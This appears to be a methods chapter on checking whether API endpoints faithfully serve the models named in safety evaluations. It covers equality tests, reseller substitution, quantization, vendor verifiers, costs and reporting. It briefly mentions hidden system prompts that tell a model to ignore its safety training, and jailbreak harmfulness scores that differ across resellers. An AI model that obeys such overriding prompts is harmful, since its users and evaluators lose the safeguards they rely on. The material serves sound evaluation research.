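Several 2026 comparisons cover Chinese models in more depth. The LessWrong study of simulated workplaces included models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Nakao and Takemoto's hospital study included many Qwen models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and worked with UK AISI on Kimi K3.

The text of Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) discusses results only for Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and none for Chinese models. Its scoring improves on the first version's by using judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI instead of a single developer. But it ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without thinking by default, while thinking cannot be turned off in Gemini 3 Pro, so even a comparison among American models mixed two modes.

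Restrictions on access can also keep American models out of Chinese studies. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 included safety results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on use from China to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese firms. A Chinese company's safety team that follows those terms cannot add Claude to its comparison, even through a foreign subsidiary. It is unclear how many evaluators have lost access. American researchers face no equivalent barrier with downloadable Chinese models, so they can more easily compare models from both countries.

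## How can a study check its endpoints and design a fair comparison?

A study can check an open-weight endpoint by comparing its replies with those of the official weights. In 2024, such a test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. These tests cost little to run, but they can miss quantized copies. Outsiders also cannot test a proprietary model this way because they don't have its weights. A fair comparison therefore also needs results from several endpoints and a rule, fixed in advance, for discarding faulty ones.

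### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model. The researcher sends the same prompts several times to the endpoint and to a reference deployment, with the same sampling settings. For any two replies to a prompt, the agreement is the share of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sets is

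D = A_RR + A_EE − 2 × A_RE,

where A_RR is the average agreement between two reference replies, A_EE the average between two endpoint replies, and A_RE the average between one of each. Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy.

Suppose two reference replies agree at 20% of positions, two endpoint replies at 26%, and a mixed pair at 21%. The distance is 0.20 + 0.26 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.04. For identical models, it would be close to zero but rarely exactly zero, because of chance. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 0.04, the researcher can shuffle the replies between the two sets a thousand times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 0.04 or more, the endpoint probably differs from the reference.

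Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models with known alterations, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt from each side of the comparison. The test typically caught about three in four quantized or watermarked copies (median power 77.4%). They then tested nine providers in the summer of 2024, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights.

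| Provider | Llama endpoints tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, DeepInfra, Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

(Liang co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

Each audit cost less than a dollar, but a flag shows only that the replies differ, not why or whether the difference matters. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps on a programming test. Amazon's Llama-3 8B passed with Wikipedia extracts but failed with chat prompts, so researchers should use prompts like those in their own study.

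### What later tests catch and miss

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one endpoint reply per prompt. They send 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint and generate 100 replies to each with the reference model. They score every reply by how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens its tokens tend to be, then find the endpoint reply's percentile among the 100 reference replies. If the models are the same, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100, so 40 of the 100 endpoint replies landing in the top tenth would show that the models differ.

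Ordinary prompts make it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the audit and switch to the real model. The score is also less sensitive to formatting than Model Equality Testing. When one provider dropped the space at the start of each Mistral reply, Model Equality Testing flagged that endpoint every time until Zhu and colleagues put the space back.

The new test reliably detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training. But both tests nearly always missed 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral.

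*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that such copies are hard to detect. The researchers trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of four models, and the classifiers distinguished 8-bit copies from the originals with 49% to 52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper copy. When 20% of replies came from an 8-bit copy, Model Equality Testing detected the difference about 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate.

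The distance formula explains this sharp drop. If a share s of replies comes from a substitute, chosen at random, the distance falls to

s² × D,

so a 20% share leaves only 4% of the original distance. The effect on a measured behaviour shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to s. If the substitute misbehaves 30 points more often than the real model, a 20% share still raises the measured rate by 6 points. A study can therefore pass the audit and still have a substantial error.

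Honest providers use different settings, which can trigger false alarms in a test for substituted models. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets its alarm threshold high enough to allow for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests and thresholds that allowed for the same configurations, neither of two earlier tests detected a substitute that produced 10% of the replies.

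Their own method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of replies, then counts the replies that still look unusual for the claimed model. For each of 26 honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm in at most 7% of simulated audits. In 13 of 16 settings, it caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. An audit cost under $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

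The developer's own endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B apparently applies a penalty that discourages repetition. Mei and colleagues count such penalties among the legitimate configurations, and their audits with short replies falsely flagged the endpoint 3.5% of the time. When they left the penalties out of those configurations, the figure was 27%. Allowing for penalties makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether the weights are right. A behavioural study also has to check the settings, since they can change how often a model refuses.

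*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether an audit can distinguish a 4-bit copy of a model from a 16-bit one depends on the model and the test prompts, so no single audit is enough to establish an endpoint's precision.

### Why these tests cannot verify a proprietary model

All these tests need a trustworthy reference. For a proprietary model, the only reference available to outsiders is the developer's own endpoint, so the tests can expose a dishonest reseller but not a hidden change by the developer.

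In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared three unofficial resellers with the official APIs. Eleven of the 24 reseller endpoints gave replies that looked more like another model's. The resellers' safety results differed from the official APIs' results in both directions. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI's API and 0.04 through one reseller. The researchers found 187 papers that had used such services.

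Model Equality Testing missed 18.67% of the known substitutions in their trial, even though every reply came from the wrong model.

Researchers can at least test whether a proprietary endpoint has changed over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable, because even a small change to the model tends to make one of them appear consistently. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at eight. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

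Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) shows that these can be used to detect a single step of fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore find out that an endpoint has changed, but not which version the developer intended to serve.

Developers could offer stronger evidence by running models on secure hardware that certifies which code and weights produced a reply. In a test by Cai and colleagues, this reduced a small Llama model's throughput by less than 3% under heavy load. However, outsiders cannot make developers use such hardware, and certification would not reveal what the weights or hidden instructions contain.

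### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

A developer of an open-weight model can publish a test of other companies' endpoints. Moonshot AI did this after users reported odd scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. Many of these users had used the wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot made its API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. It then found wider differences between its API and third-party ones. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the resulting six checks.

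| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Settings that the endpoint does not enforce |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | Basic faults in image handling, in five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Memory and quantization faults that appear only in long replies |
| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls that are missing, unnecessary or malformed |
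| SWE-Bench (software repair) | Faults that affect a complete agent task |

An endpoint must pass the first check before the others begin. Moonshot has not released the software repair test, because it depends on the company's own test environment. Running the full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

The tool-calling check has two measures, which Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* defines. Trigger similarity asks whether the endpoint calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's API:

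F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of requests on which both the endpoint and Moonshot's API call a tool, FP the number on which only the endpoint does, and FN the number on which only Moonshot's API does. Schema accuracy is the share of the endpoint's tool calls that have the required format. The table shows some results from 15 November 2025.

| Model | Provider | Tool calls | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
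|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 76% on average in repeat runs | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 1,703 | At least 73% | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 1,893 | At least 73% | 84.6% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 3,657 | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| K2 0905 | Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 84% on average in repeat runs | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

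Moonshot's API matches its own earlier decisions only 76% or 84% of the time because sampling is random. Moonshot therefore set the pass marks at 73% and 80%, slightly below the lowest scores from its repeat runs.

Call counts show whether an endpoint calls tools too often or too rarely, which trigger similarity does not. Compared with Moonshot's 1,958 calls, Chutes made about 1,910 of the same calls and about 1,750 extra ones. Nebius made only about 490 of the 1,274 Moonshot calls it was compared with. In a test of dangerous tool use, Kimi might therefore look less safe on Chutes and safer on Nebius.

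Moonshot has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to Kimi, and the test treats its API as correct by definition. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promotes the official API as a major improvement for tool calling. But Moonshot published half of the test requests, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* lets anyone run those 2,000 requests with separate software. Several competitors also got perfect schema accuracy, which would be odd if Moonshot had designed the test to make them fail.

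### Which way of reaching the model is best?

| Route | Fidelity | Cost | Data security | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Matches the official product, including its filters | The developer's price | The developer receives the prompts | Developer can change or retire the model |
| One fixed provider | Good or poor, so it needs a check | Varies greatly between providers | One outside company receives the prompts | Fair, unless the provider changes its set-up |
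| Router at default settings | An unknown mixture | Often low | Several companies may receive the prompts | Poor |
| Own or rented hardware | High if the set-up is correct | Rent, even while idle | Best on the researcher's own machines | Best, because researchers can save the weights and software |

Self-hosting an open-weight model gives a study the most control, but it does not guarantee that the model will behave like the original. For example, the first run of Kimi K2 on vLLM was faulty.

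API prices are low enough that most studies can afford several endpoints. Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 replies in 2026 for $29.92, or about two cents per hundred. Agents cost more because they resend the conversation at every step. Suppose a study has 1,000 agent runs of 50 calls each, and each call uses 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The study would cost about $220 at the average prices in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, which are $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Prices for individual endpoints can be far from these averages, as they were for GLM-5.3.

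At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, $220 rents one GPU for 73 hours, which is plenty for a small model. Kimi K2 needs 16 GPUs, so the same money would rent them for under five hours, and Moonshot's full set of checks would cost about $720.

A sensible plan is for researchers to run small open-weight models on their own hardware and large ones through two or three fixed providers. If the budget allows, they can rent GPUs for a few hours to generate reference replies for the large models. A router's default settings are fine for a first look at a model, but not for published results.

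### Is a capability check enough?

A study of behaviour needs more than a capability check, because an endpoint can answer test questions correctly and still refuse or deceive at a different rate from the model it is supposed to serve. A capability check can also miss the substitution of another model if the two score similarly on the chosen benchmark. One reseller seemed to serve Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B under the name GPT-4o mini. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two models directly, Qwen scored 42.9% on GPQA and GPT-4o mini scored 44.6%. AIME 2025 would have revealed the swap, since Qwen scored 3.3% on it and GPT-4o mini scored 14.4%.

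Capability checks still help rule out broken endpoints, and the Endpoint Accuracy Index provides some existing results. But the R1 re-run shows that a small check can miss even a fault that garbles a fifth of the reasoning.

A behavioural study should therefore also run a sample of its own test on both the endpoint and the reference. If the reference misbehaves in 20% of runs, about 290 runs on each side give an 80% chance of detecting an endpoint that misbehaves in 30%. Detecting a rate of 25% with the same chance takes about 1,100 runs on each side.

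Two endpoints may behave differently even if a study finds no significant difference between them. If each misbehaves in 20% of 300 runs, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 6 percentage points on either side of zero. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference they can tolerate, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit.

### A worked design

Suppose a study runs an open-weight model 400 times on each of three endpoints. All three pass the capability and tool-calling checks, apply the requested settings and complete nearly every request. The model misbehaves in 22% of runs on endpoint A, 30% on B and 41% on C. The study also runs a proprietary model 400 times. The table shows the gap between the two models in percentage points if the proprietary model misbehaves in 10% or 27% of runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

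| Endpoint | Open-weight rate | Gap if the proprietary rate is 10% | Gap if the proprietary rate is 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | +12 (7 to 17) | −5 (−11 to +1) |
| B | 30% | +20 (15 to 25) | +3 (−3 to +9) |
| C | 41% | +31 (25 to 37) | +14 (8 to 20) |

At 10%, the proprietary model misbehaves less than the open-weight model on every endpoint, so the ranking is consistent. At 27%, it looks worse than the open-weight model on A but better on B and C, so the study should report that the ranking depends on the endpoint.

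Pooling the three endpoints would hide the differences between them. Their simple average is 31%, above 27%. But if A handles 70% of customers' requests, B 20% and C 10%, the average weighted by requests is 25.5%, below 27%. Pooling makes sense if the endpoints differ by no more than chance would explain, but here the standard errors are only 2 to 2.5 points, so chance cannot explain the spread. Pooling also makes sense if the goal is to measure what customers encounter on average and each endpoint's share of traffic is known.

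More runs would make each endpoint's rate more precise but would provide little information about untested endpoints. If the three were a random sample of sound endpoints, the 95% interval for the average of all such endpoints would be roughly 7% to 55%. The clear result at 10% therefore applies only to these three, and a wider claim would require testing more endpoints.

A reference deployment of the official weights can help explain the spread between endpoints. If it misbehaves in 23% of runs, A is close to the official weights, while the set-ups at B and C add about 7 and 18 percentage points. A study of what the developer's training produced should use the 23% figure, while one of what customers encounter should keep all three endpoints.

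**Discarding** an endpoint is justified if it fails a check that the researchers chose before seeing the behavioural results, for example because it ignores settings, returns garbled text or scores below the pass mark on tool calling. A high misbehaviour rate alone doesn't justify it. Dropping C because 41% looks suspicious would lower the simple average from 31% to 26%, moving it from above a proprietary model's 27% to below it.

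Researchers can set a pass mark as Moonshot did, by running the reference several times. If they use the lowest of n scores as the mark, a perfectly faithful endpoint has a 1 in n + 1 chance of falling below it, which is 17% with five runs and 5% with 19. Setting the mark slightly lower reduces this risk. Researchers should retest an endpoint that fails, since a temporary overload may have caused the failure, and they should still publish that endpoint's results separately.

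The proprietary model needs similar care, even though there is no public reference to check it against. Researchers can spread its runs over several days, alternate them with the open-weight runs and repeat a small set of prompts at the end to look for changes. If a licensed cloud also offers the model, a sample of runs there would show whether results differ between the two services.

### What to report

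A behavioural study should report the parts of Li and colleagues' service object that can affect behaviour, along with the settings, the safeguards and how it scored the replies.

| What to report | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and the host's name for it | Two different sets of weights under one name |
| Provider, exact endpoint and routing rules | A change of provider that looks like an experimental effect |
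| Dates of all runs and the order of conditions | A temporary fault or an unannounced update |
| Precision, inference engine and its version, or "unknown" | Effects of quantization or hidden default settings |
| System prompt, chat template and API format | Missing markers, added instructions or broken tool calls |
| Sampling settings, with evidence that they took effect | A temperature that the service ignored or converted |
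| Thinking mode, effort level and reasoning tokens used | A model that ran in the wrong mode |
| Scaffold, its budget and whether it returned earlier reasoning | An agent that ran out of budget or lost its plan between steps |
| Output limit, failed, empty and cut-off replies, and how the study scored them | Missing answers counted as safe or wrong |
| Outside filters and the number of replies they blocked | A filter's refusals credited to the model |
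| Which text the judge could read | A gap caused by visible reasoning |
| Number of prompts and of repeats per prompt | Repeats counted as independent evidence |
| Endpoint checks, with the reference, sample size and pass mark | A faulty deployment, or a check too small to find one |
| Results for every endpoint, including discarded ones | An order that depends on which endpoints the authors kept |
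| Reasons for including or leaving out models | A claim that goes beyond the models tested |
| Full transcripts, where it is safe to publish them | Garbled text and grading mistakes that averages hide |
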